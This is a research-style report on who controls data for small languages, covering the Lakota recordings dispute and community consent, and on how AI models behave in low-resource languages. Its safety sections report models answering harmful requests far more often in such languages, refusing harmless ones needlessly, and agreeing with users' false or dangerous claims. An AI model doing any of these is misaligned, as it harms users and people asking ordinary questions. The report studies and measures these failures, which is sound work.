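Several of these claims conflicted over Lakota, a language of the northern Great Plains. Two Europeans, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the non-profit Lakota Language Consortium, which makes dictionaries, textbooks and apps. The consortium says its materials have helped over 20,000 students in more than 60 school systems since 2004.

Schafer (2024), reporting for the news service ICT, writes that Ullrich began working in 2005 with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. The consortium paid elders up to $50 an hour, and they signed a release. It gave the consortium, and any company acting with its permission, "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" the recordings in all current or future formats. Read literally, the release would probably cover an AI company that bought a licence from the consortium, though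 an elder signing in 2007 is unlikely to have had that in mind.

After Delores Taken Alive died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for the recordings of her. He told Schafer that Ullrich said he couldn't share them without a grant. The next January, Taken Alive made a lesson on the learning app Memrise from the consortium's grammar book, for which his grandmother had been a main source. The consortium sent Memrise a copyright notice, and Memrise deleted the lesson.

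In the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, Taken Alive says the words belong to his ancestors, his children and his unborn grandchildren, so he should not need an outside organisation's permission to teach them. He also argues that elders in a poor county may need the money too much to refuse the release. From tax filings, he calculates that the consortium took in about $1.35 million over five years from merchandise, classes and services, though this is before costs and doesn't show that it made a profit. He wants Lakota people to hold the rights, get the first chance at any work with the data, and receive royalties when others profit from it. He cites Te Hiku Media's licence as a model.

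The consortium bases its position on the elders' own consent. By Taken Alive's account, when he asked it to consult his father before sharing a recording of his grandmother, Delores, it replied that she had given permission herself. *Speaking Authorship*, a student article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, reports that the consortium has repeatedly said it did not copyright the language itself. The consortium is also less of an outside body than it was, since by late 2024 Ullrich was the only non-Native member of its board.

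In 2023 the consortium's leaders accused Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, of campaigning to defame them, and filed a complaint with South Dakota's education board. The board let the couple keep their teaching licences. In October 2024 the Standing Rock council, which had already banished the consortium, voted to sue for the recordings and the works derived from them.

The tribe's suit includes six claims for breach of contract and one under its Cultural Resource Code of 2015. The code makes cultural resources found on tribal land the tribe's property and forbids buying or selling them on the reservation. Its definition of cultural resources may include "intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language". The Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in the tribal court in May, argues that the contract claims missed a six-year deadline and that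 the code does not apply to anything done before it existed. The motion adds that the consortium sent the tribe the 12 recordings at issue in October 2022, with a free and irrevocable licence.

Their remaining argument, which bears most directly on who decides, is that under the tribe's reading of the code, a member who sold a written version of a traditional story, or dubbed a film into Lakota for profit, would need the council's permission. They ask the court to apply the code only to works that the tribe owns for another reason, such as having made or bought them. mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit* describes the tribe as claiming automatic ownership of every cultural story, song and interview its members create on the reservation. mctlaw represents the consortium, so the tribe might put its claim more narrowly.

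Neither reading seems satisfactory. The tribe's reading, as the consortium presents it, would give the council a veto over tribal members' creative work. The consortium's reading would make the code's mention of language nearly redundant, since the tribe could already object if someone took recordings it owned. A rule that required the council's approval only when an outsider acquires exclusive rights would protect both the storyteller and the grandson. The disputed passages don't make this distinction, so the council would probably have to write such a rule.

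*Speaking Authorship* proposes that Congress presume that a tribe and any non-indigenous person who makes teaching materials in its language are joint authors of those materials. Under US law, each joint author can normally use a work and grant others non-exclusive licenses to it, provided they share the profits with their co-authors. Under this proposal, the tribe itself could have put the grammar lesson on Memrise, but it could not have stopped the consortium from licensing the same lesson to an AI company.

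### Which Lakota people?

The Lakota Language Reclamation Project holds that only Lakota and Dakota people have the right to decide how their language is used. But they have several governments, which disagree. Nine tribes wrote letters supporting the Taken Alives, according to Schafer. The Oglala Sioux Tribe did not, and had previously supported the consortium, which works with three schools on the tribe's reservation.

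The Cheyenne River Sioux Tribal Council's *Resolution No. 91-07-CR* declares an intention to protect Lakota ownership of the language "on behalf of the entire Lakota Oyate" (people). The Rosebud Sioux Tribe requires outside academics to get written permission from its historic preservation office to study the tribe's cultural history on its reservation. One council's resolution can't bind the others, so a developer with the Oglala council's approval could still find that two other councils objected.

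Code Switch's *Who Does Culture Belong To?* (2025) reports that Lakota people also disagree about whether to standardise the language at all. Violet Catches, a first-language speaker, created the spelling that Taken Alive uses. He says the iPhone's Lakota settings use the spelling the consortium popularised. A language model trained mostly on the consortium's books would tend to use that spelling too. Whoever holds the most text can therefore end up choosing the standard for everybody, perhaps without meaning to.

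### When a speaker wants what the community refuses

A tribal council might decide that nobody may use its archive to train a chatbot, while a member living a thousand miles away wants one so that her children can practise the language. She may never have voted for the council, and an English speaker in her position would not need anyone's permission. If her dialect differs from the council's, even a tool it approves may not help her, because the archive includes few speakers of her dialect.

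This seems to me the most serious objection to collective control, but its force depends on what the council claims.

If a community claims only its own archive, a speaker can still record her relatives or give her voice to a public collection such as Common Voice. If it claims the language itself, as the Cheyenne River resolution does, it also claims a say over what she does with her own speech. The difference matters less when a language has only a handful of speakers left, because the archive may be most of what exists.

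But removing the council would not put her in charge. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that every design choice favours some speakers over others, and that a few for-profit companies currently make those choices. That is a good reason to want a check on the companies, but not to trust any particular council. Community control can also produce more data. Olewale and colleagues cite evidence from the Pacific that community-led documentation can yield larger and better datasets than documentation by visiting linguists.

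Omino proposes consent by stages. Developers consult the community before they approach individuals, they check again later rather than rely on one permission, and the community can veto harmful uses. A community might approve a dictation tool but refuse voice cloning, and each speaker would then decide whether to take part. This protects people who don't want to be included, but it does less for the mother who wants a chatbot, unless the veto is limited to harm in practice and the council has to give its reasons.

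Omino also proposes that communities be able to take their data back and move it elsewhere. Individual speakers could have the same right, so that consent given in 2026 would not bind them forever. Revocation would not undo training that has already happened. The power to revoke also doesn't always favour the community. Standing Rock can rely on its copies of the 12 recordings because the consortium cannot revoke the licence.

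A language's data can also have several stewards. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, people are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it there, Amber Craig told Hill. If each district looks after its own recordings, as the tribes discussing guardianship of the Waikato voice may do, one group's refusal doesn't bind the others, and a dialect is less likely to depend on people who don't speak it. This arrangement requires more negotiation and more servers to pay for. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* notes that building trust and governance takes time and limits how fast datasets can grow. That can also mean a longer wait for speakers who need a tool.

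### One council, or four states

Collective control is easiest to defend for a language like Makah, which has one tribe, one elected council and, when FLAIR's work there was described, 16 speakers. The council could consult every speaker. If one refused, developers could leave out that person's recordings and lose about 6% of the data, assuming everyone had contributed equally. Even here, most of the tribe's voters don't speak the language. The council would have the legal authority to close its archive over the objections of all 16 speakers, but it would then have a poor claim to speak for them.

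Kurdish is a much harder case. It has tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and large communities in Europe. The Kurdistan Region of Iraq has its own government, but a Kurd in Turkey or Berlin has no vote there. The two largest varieties, Kurmanji and Sorani, usually use different alphabets, so a decision that suited one could leave the other without tools. No single body could plausibly refuse on behalf of all these people, and a refusal would achieve little because so many others hold recordings. A Kurdish broadcaster or archive can still set terms for its own collection, and a speaker in Berlin can record her voice for whomever she likes.

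Her choice also affects other speakers. A speech recogniser trained on donated Kurmanji recordings could help the police in any of the four states transcribe private calls, including those of people who donated nothing. Individual consent doesn't deal with that risk, and Kurdish has no council that could. The people who run each collection can forbid surveillance in their terms, as Te Hiku Media does, but a police force that obtained the model would have little reason to comply.

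## Are models less safe in languages with little data, and why?

The earliest studies found that AI models were far less safe in low-resource languages. In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with under 15% in high-resource ones. The 79% figure combines several languages, and the rate in any single one was lower. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as frequent in low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, describes both findings.

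Developers have since replaced the models in those studies. Tests published in 2026 still find a gap, but the most detailed ones use small open models. "Less safe" can also refer to several different failures:

- Harmful compliance: the model helps with a request it should refuse.
- Needless refusal: the model refuses a harmless request.
- Agreement: the model backs up a user's false or dangerous claim.
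- Incoherence: the model gives a useless answer, which a judge counts as safe because it contains no harmful help.

### Harmful compliance in 2026

The clearest recent figures come from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, and used another model, GPT-4o mini, to classify each answer as a refusal or not. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public copy of the web.

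On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven languages with a moderate amount of data, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

The choice of model mattered almost as much as the language. In the low-resource languages, Google's Gemma 2 refused 70.3% of harmful requests, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 32.5% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 refused 28.8%. All three models date from 2024, but a community running a model on its own hardware is most likely to use a small open one like these.

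*LSR* (2026) tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in the other languages. The test had only 14 requests, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points of a language's refusal rate. Google has since released newer models.

The leading laboratories' latest models may well do better, but the companies publish little evidence about low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Across these seven languages, 94.67% of answers gave no harmful help when the model ran without standing instructions, and 99.53% with the instructions used on Claude's website. None of the seven is low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' measure. One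 of them could also be much weaker than the average suggests. Six languages at 96% and one at 87% would still average about 94.7%.

Anthropic does test what its models know in low-resource languages, and it first reported the accuracy gap between English and some of them in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on an exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. A model that can pass an exam in Yoruba presumably understands most harmful requests in that language, but it may not refuse them. GPT-4 was one of the strongest models of its time and still had a large safety gap.

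OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its main results for harmful requests without a breakdown by language, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the model is as safe in Hausa as in English.

### Needless refusals and useless answers

A model that refused everything would never help with a harmful request, so the refusal rate for harmful requests means little without the rate for harmless ones. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests models in African languages, argues for measuring both.

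The models Aziz and colleagues tested refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests across the six low-resource languages. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5 refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Its refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful in either language. Fable 5.1 refused at most 0.34% of harmless requests in the seven languages Anthropic tested.

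Some of the apparent refusals may have been muddled answers. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of GPT-4o mini's judgements and found 92.5% agreement. However, the model wrongly labelled answers as refusals more often than it missed real ones, so the true refusal rate for harmful requests could be somewhat lower than they report.

Incoherent answers distort the figures more when a judge looks only for harmful help. For example, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports results for four tool-using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages, so on this measure the models were safer in those languages.

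Of the English answers that the judge had called non-harmful, 70.1% were refusals. In six other languages, the share was only 23.3% to 60.8%, and many of the remaining answers in those languages were misunderstandings or unusable text.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and 100 in a language with little data. In English it gives 60 harmful answers and refuses 40 times. In the other language it gives 50 harmful answers, refuses 15 times and writes nonsense 35 times. The harm rate is lower in the second language, 50% against 60%. But of the 65 responses in that language that make sense, 50 are harmful, or 77%.

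If the developer improves the model's command of the language without teaching it to refuse harmful requests, some of those 35 useless answers will become harmful ones. A community that has worked hard to make a model fluent could then find that the model gives harmful answers more often.

This problem seems to shrink in larger models. In models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, refusals made up 55.2% to 81.2% of the non-harmful answers, depending on the language. In commercial models with private weights, the range was 65.6% to 92.2%.

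### Agreement with the user

Models often agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models and 38 languages. The 33 topics ranged from entertainment to illegal activities, so some of the opinions tested were harmless.

The researchers didn't ask the models to write anything, because a model that writes a language badly might produce an answer nobody could classify. They gave each model a user's statement and two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing, and calculated which reply the model considered more likely. The score for a reply y to a statement x is:

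S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the reply, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the statement and the preceding tokens. If the agreeing reply has the higher score, the model counts as agreeing. The table shows how often this happened, in percent.

| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages nearly absent from fine-tuning data |
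|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The middle column includes Hindi and Urdu. Aziz and colleagues place Hindi one class higher, so "low-resource" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

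Shah and colleagues interpret the last column as a collapse of safety training, but some of the results may simply reflect models not understanding the language. A model that understood nothing would choose between the two replies roughly at random and agree about half the time, and most of the column's figures are fairly close to 50%. Random choice is less likely to explain the worst results, in which several models agreed with the user more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Even in those cases, the agreeing replies might have scored higher because their wording was more common.

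The gap was about as large on neutral topics as on safety-critical ones. In Qwen, agreement was more frequent in the last group of languages than in the first, by 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety-critical ones. This suggests a general weakness in these languages rather than one specific to safety.

Sarvam-M, which its developers specialised for Indian languages, agreed no more often in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one, but did very badly in the last group. Shah and colleagues attribute this to its training data and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English may leave a common English word whole but break a Khmer word into many fragments. General-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen agreed more often in languages with more fragments per word. Shah and colleagues call the evidence causal, but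 languages with badly fragmented words also tend to have little training text. Training the same model on the same text with two tokenizers would show how much the tokenizer matters.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model may help with a harmful request in Khmer because it failed to detect the harm. It may also have detected the harm and still not refused, because developers train models to refuse mostly in English and a few other large languages. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, and the remedies differ. A model that can't detect harm in Khmer probably needs more training in Khmer, whereas one that can may need only a small adjustment.

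Aziz and colleagues looked for the answer in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction". They then gave every request a harmfulness score:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

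s(x) = h(x) · v

Here the two μs are the averages, v is the direction scaled to length one, h(x) is the activation at the end of request x, and s(x) is the score. A high score means the activation resembles those for harmful requests in languages like English.

The scores worked surprisingly well in other languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected from chance. Several of the good results were in languages where the model rarely refused.

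But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In Khmer, they average 4 and 1. The score still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in Khmer, but most harmful ones score below 5, so the model answers them. When the researchers artificially raised the scores in Qwen, the model refused many more harmful requests in low-resource languages, though it needed a bigger increase than in high-resource ones.

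*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports similar evidence for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful requests produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal they produced in English. The models represented literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the requests very similarly, which the study interprets as a sign that they encoded the meaning without connecting it to refusal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model could represent two versions of a request similarly without recognising either as harmful.

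#### Evidence that models sometimes miss the harm

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, also examined the internal activations of three small open models, including the same Llama and Qwen models that Aziz and colleagues used. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using these activations. The classifiers worked well in languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Hindi and Indonesian. In Yoruba and Zulu, their accuracy fell close to chance in the later stages of the models' processing. In Guarani, the activations for harmful and harmless requests barely formed separate groups at any stage.

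The two studies therefore disagree about Yoruba, possibly because they looked at different points in the models. Aziz and colleagues took their scores from a single stage, roughly in the middle, and the information may fade in later stages.

Another possible reason is the choice of harmless requests. Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length, so only the meaning could distinguish them. Aziz and colleagues tested 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests without matching them in this way. A score can separate unmatched requests partly by topic or style, which may make the models seem better at recognising harm than they are. However, Ifebi and colleagues used Google Translate for all their translations. If it garbled the Guarani, the harmful requests may have lost much of their harmful meaning.

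A more direct test is to ask a model what a request means. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the four smaller models correctly summarised the harmful goal for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in the four lower-resource languages. Yet in the main experiment the same models gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time in those languages, so they apparently helped with some requests that they couldn't summarise. A model may need to recognise only a few key words to produce something harmful, or the test may have understated what the models understood because it required a summary in English.

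#### Which explanation fits better?

When a model answers harmful requests in a language it handles moderately well, the data suggest that it usually detects the harm but fails to act on it. Both studies of model internals found that activations in these languages usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model answers the harmful ones. In languages with the least data, such as Guarani and Zulu, the model probably also fails to detect much of the harm. Ifebi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they found that Swahili did considerably worse than other languages with a comparable amount of data.

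"Recognise" is a stronger word than these studies support, because a researcher's classifier can find information in the activations that the model never uses. Raising the scores did make the models refuse, so the direction does affect their behaviour, but this doesn't prove that a model noticed the danger, in any ordinary sense, and answered anyway.

The balance also varies between models, so an explanation that holds for one can be mostly wrong for another. Aziz and colleagues examined the harmful requests that models still answered after the remedy described below was applied. The classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of these cases for Gemma, but in only 32.2% for Qwen. In the rest of Qwen's cases, the model answered even though the classifier had identified the harm and the remedy had pushed the model to refuse.

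### Borrowing refusals from other languages

If the main fault is that the model's internal harmfulness scores are too low, a developer may be able to correct it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues added a small classifier that labels each incoming request as harmful or harmless. The program then raises the harmfulness score for harmful requests and removes the harmfulness signal for harmless ones, so that the model is less likely to refuse them needlessly.

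They first tried this with examples from high-resource languages only, then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language itself. The table gives average refusal rates, in percent, over the six low-resource languages.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests refused, original model | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| With examples from high-resource languages | 55.1 | 84.3 | 24.3 |
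| With 64 added examples in the language | 62.7 | 90.8 | 48.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, original model | 13.5 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| With 64 added examples in the language | 20.2 | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Transfer from high-resource languages produced most of the gain in Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse. Llama improved only with examples in the language. Across all three models, the full method raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, but also raised needless refusals from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam hardly changed.

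A few speakers could write sixty-four examples in a day or two, and a community that runs the model itself doesn't have to publish them. That makes this remedy much more realistic for a small language than collecting the hundreds of thousands of examples in some safety datasets.

Even with the added examples, Llama refused fewer than half of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, and only about a third in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues did not test the method against people who try to get around refusals. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so a community can use it on Llama, but only OpenAI could use it on ChatGPT.

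### Safety data in the language

The alternative is to train on safety examples in the language, either to change the model itself or to build a separate guard model that screens requests and answers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several such projects:

- CultureGuard trained a guard model on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. Language models generated the examples and native speakers checked them. The result outperformed guards trained on translated English data.
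- SEALGuard, for Southeast Asian languages, used a collection of 266,000 prompts, some local and some translated. It increased the success rate in stopping harmful requests by 48% over LlamaGuard, a guard model centred on English.
- A Hindi project found that 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.
- A project for Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore, reduced toxic output by 99%.

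These gains are not comparable because the projects measured different things in different ways. Singlish is close enough to English that a model already understands much of it, so the 99% is weak evidence of what would happen in Khmer. The Hindi result is probably the most encouraging for smaller languages because it suggests that careful selection can make up for a good deal of missing data. Even so, 40,000 examples is more than three times the number of sentences that the Hula volunteers in Papua New Guinea collected for translation.

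Machine translation can help or hurt a safety classifier, depending on how it is used. LionGuard 2, another Singaporean guard model, performed worse when crudely translated text was added to its training data. But in most low-resource languages, another team got better results by translating a text into English and checking it with an English classifier than by using a multilingual classifier. Translating the text before checking it requires a translator good enough to preserve the main idea, and it lets the classifier work in the language it handles best. Training on translations can instead teach a guard model phrases that no speaker would use. A community with a decent translator and no safety data could reasonably start by screening in English, though this would miss insults and threats that lose their force in translation.

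Training a model on refusals from a stronger model can also make it less safe. In one experiment, researchers trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the rate of harmful compliance in some cases, by up to 16.6 percentage points, apparently because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous examples made the increase smaller.

### When a community adapts a model

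Lemofouet and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on harmless text in a new language can weaken its refusals. This matters to communities because many of their projects start with this kind of fine-tuning. HiTZ adapted Llama to Basque, and the Waikato researchers fine-tuned an earlier Llama on Māori text. Neither group intended harm, but the fine-tuning could still have made their models less safe.

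A community that adapts a model therefore can't rely on the original developer's safety results. It should test the model before and after training, in both English and its own language, because people can still use the adapted model in English. It can also include examples of good refusals in the training data.

A few hundred requests can be enough for such a test. If refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 80%, sending 200 harmful requests before and after would detect the drop about four times in five. A test with 20 would usually miss it, because only two answers would be expected to change. The test also needs a similar number of harmless requests to catch needless refusals.

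The risk is not a good argument against adapting models. A general model that answers harmful requests in a language it handles poorly is also unsafe, and the community has no say over how the developer fixes it. But more speakers will probably use an adapted model, so its mistakes will affect more people.

### Too few people to write and judge the tests

Testing a model in a language requires people who speak it to write the requests and read the answers. At two minutes an answer, one person would need more than 13 hours to read the 400 answers from the harmful half of the test above. A second reader, to check that the first one's judgements are consistent, would double that. A large company can hire readers for Hindi, but if a language has only a dozen elderly speakers, some of them would have to spend days reading about poisons and suicide when they could be teaching.

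*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* argues that a shortage of qualified evaluators, as well as of training data, now limits progress. Researchers could often test older language programs by comparing their output with a correct answer, but judging a chatbot's safety requires someone who knows the language and culture well enough to notice a veiled threat or dangerous advice. A major benchmark of language skills covers 64 of Africa's 2,144 languages, and regional language models serve only 20. In the Americas, benchmarks cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 indigenous languages. The benchmark figures are for tests of any kind, and Lemofouet and colleagues note that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions.

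Most researchers therefore use a language model as the judge and have people check a sample of its judgements. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 judgements, which would be about 26 per language if spread evenly over all 23 languages. That is enough to show that the judge works in general, but too few to show that it works in Sinhala. A judge is also likely to be least reliable in the languages where the tested model is weakest, because both learned from much the same web text.

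In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, one author, a native speaker, checked a sample of the judge's decisions. This is better than no check, but it can't show whether another Somali speaker would have disagreed. Shah and colleagues found two fluent volunteers for each of their 38 languages, mostly students they knew at their university. That approach works for Tamil or Khmer but not for a language whose speakers live far from a university or rarely attend one.

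Paying more people would help, but the work can be harmful. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* describes how global AI companies already rely on poorly paid workers in places such as Africa to label toxic material, which often harms them psychologically. A community that governs its own test could set better terms, including who reads what and when they may stop. It could also have a language model sort the obvious cases first, so that speakers read mainly the unclear ones and a random sample of the rest to catch the model's mistakes.

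Translated tests save speakers' time but leave out local dangers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. A list of harmful requests translated from English into Hausa would probably omit those products, because its writers would not know they existed. People who ask about them may mean no harm, so a refusal would not be enough. The model has to warn them that the products are toxic, and a test needs a Hausa speaker who can tell whether the answer is right.

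## Whose values does a model express in a minority language?

People ask chatbots factual questions, such as whether a product is toxic, but they also ask whether to lend money to a cousin or how to turn down a marriage proposal. Good advice on these personal questions depends partly on values. When a model answers in a minority language, those values could come from the language's speakers, from English text, or from whoever wrote most of the text the model learned the language from.

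Nobody can observe a model's values directly, so researchers look for them in its output. They can test four things:

- Survey answers: the model answers an opinion question that people have also answered.
- Advice on dilemmas: the model judges what somebody should do when two values conflict.
- Word choice: the model completes a sentence or translates one, and researchers look at the words it picks.
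- What the model treats as normal: the model fills in details that the user left open, such as whether the cook in a story is a man.

### Why a translated questionnaire can mislead

The obvious test is to translate a questionnaire, give it to the model and compare its answers with people's, but the translation may be wrong. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) used Google Translate to translate 4,900 unfinished English sentences about social groups into Swahili, and native speakers found errors throughout. For instance, the program translated "mixed-race" literally instead of using "chotara", and used the made-up word "Msikh" for a Sikh, whom Swahili speakers call "Mkalasinga". A model's strange completion may therefore be a reasonable response to a mistranslated prompt.

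The questions may also suit another society better than the one being studied. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares models' advice across languages using dilemmas from an English-language forum, which it acknowledges may reflect Western assumptions. Even a well-translated question can measure different things in different places. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that the value scales of the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, don't compare well outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

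For most minority languages, researchers have no survey of speakers' values to compare a model's answers with. The World Values Survey requires a translation only for languages that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) explain in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. Māori, the Sámi languages and most indigenous languages of Brazil fall far below that. A researcher who asks a model the survey's questions in Māori can compare its answers only with those of New Zealanders in general, most of whom don't speak Māori.

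*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that taking only a model's most likely answer, instead of sampling many answers, misestimates how closely the model matches people. The models' answers were also more consistent across questions than people's answers are, so a model can match a country's average on each question without combining answers the way its residents do. On the study's measure of how answers to different questions relate, models differed from human populations by 1.1 to 2.1, while human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95.

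Models' answers to direct questions also differ from the patterns in their writing. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to eight models. In requests that didn't mention gender, they also asked the models for film scripts, podcasts and other media about a person doing each job or task.

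The direct answers of the five general-purpose models correlated closely with the national surveys (0.81 on average). But the same models wrote mostly about men. Their direct answers corresponded to a male share of 44% on average, compared with 66% in their writing. For cooks, the male share was 16% in direct answers and 79% in writing. Men outnumber women about three to one in film and television, so the models may have learned this pattern from scripts.

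In India, Kenya and Nigeria, this shift towards men was small for English prompts. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the problem.

One limit of the survey is that it asked people who usually does a task, not who should, so it measures what they see as normal. Another is that its respondents, recruited through Facebook advertisements, were younger, more urban and more educated than their countries' populations. Kazemi and colleagues also compared the Yoruba output with the answers of Nigerians in general, not of Yoruba speakers.

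### The Bible as training data

For many small languages, the longest text that also exists in English is the New Testament. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) describes an audit of a web dataset in which 141 of 498 languages had significant amounts of Bible text. Meta trained its speech model MMS on recorded readings of the New Testament. Developers like to use the Bible because it is usually free, carefully translated, and divided into numbered verses, which make it easy to match sentences across more than 2,000 languages.

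The translators often hoped to win converts, and many indigenous people associate their work with colonial violence. In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) measured how training on such text affects a translation model. Most of the team works at IBM in Brazil and collaborates with a community near São Paulo that speaks Guarani Mbya, an indigenous language with about 8,000 speakers.

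They started with a German-to-English translator and fine-tuned it to translate Guarani Mbya into English. They had 3,155 sentence pairs from a dictionary, traditional stories and teaching texts, and 6,340 verses of the New Testament. They tested each version on 300 everyday sentences and on the Gospel of Matthew, which they had left out of the training data.

| Guarani Mbya training data | BLEU, everyday sentences | chrF, everyday sentences | BLEU, Bible verses |
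|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Bible only | 7 | 20 | 24 |
| Dictionary and stories only | 11 | 25 | 3 |
| Bible first, then dictionary and stories | 15 | 32 | 11 |
| Both together | 15 | 32 | 28 |

Unlike BLEU, chrF counts overlapping strings of letters, so it gives some credit for nearly correct words. Adding the Bible improved both scores on everyday sentences, though a BLEU score of 15 is still poor.

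The researchers then read all 300 everyday translations from the version trained on both together. They judged that 14 (4.7%) might contain biblical language. Only two were clear cases, both containing the word "Jesus". In one of them, "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus".

Some of the other 12 are doubtful, such as "a bagel of dust" and "the dove dove". Domingues and colleagues don't report a full count for the version trained without the Bible, which would have shown how often such phrases appear by chance. The true contamination rate is probably between the 0.7% that is certain and 4.7%. A filter could remove sentences containing "Jesus", but it would miss "the one who drinks the spirit remains in it", which the translator produced from a sentence about birds singing in the evening.

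More everyday sentences might have helped as much as adding the Bible verses did. With dictionary data alone, the BLEU score rose from 8 to 11 as the training set grew from 1,500 pairs to just over 3,000. If it kept rising at that rate, about 2,000 more everyday pairs would add the same four points as the 6,340 verses. The extrapolation is rough, but the Hula volunteers in Papua New Guinea produced six times that many pairs.

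The researchers advise against a general release of the contaminated translator but leave the decision to the Guarani Mbya community. If the community needs a translator urgently, the researchers suggest giving access only to members who understand the risk.

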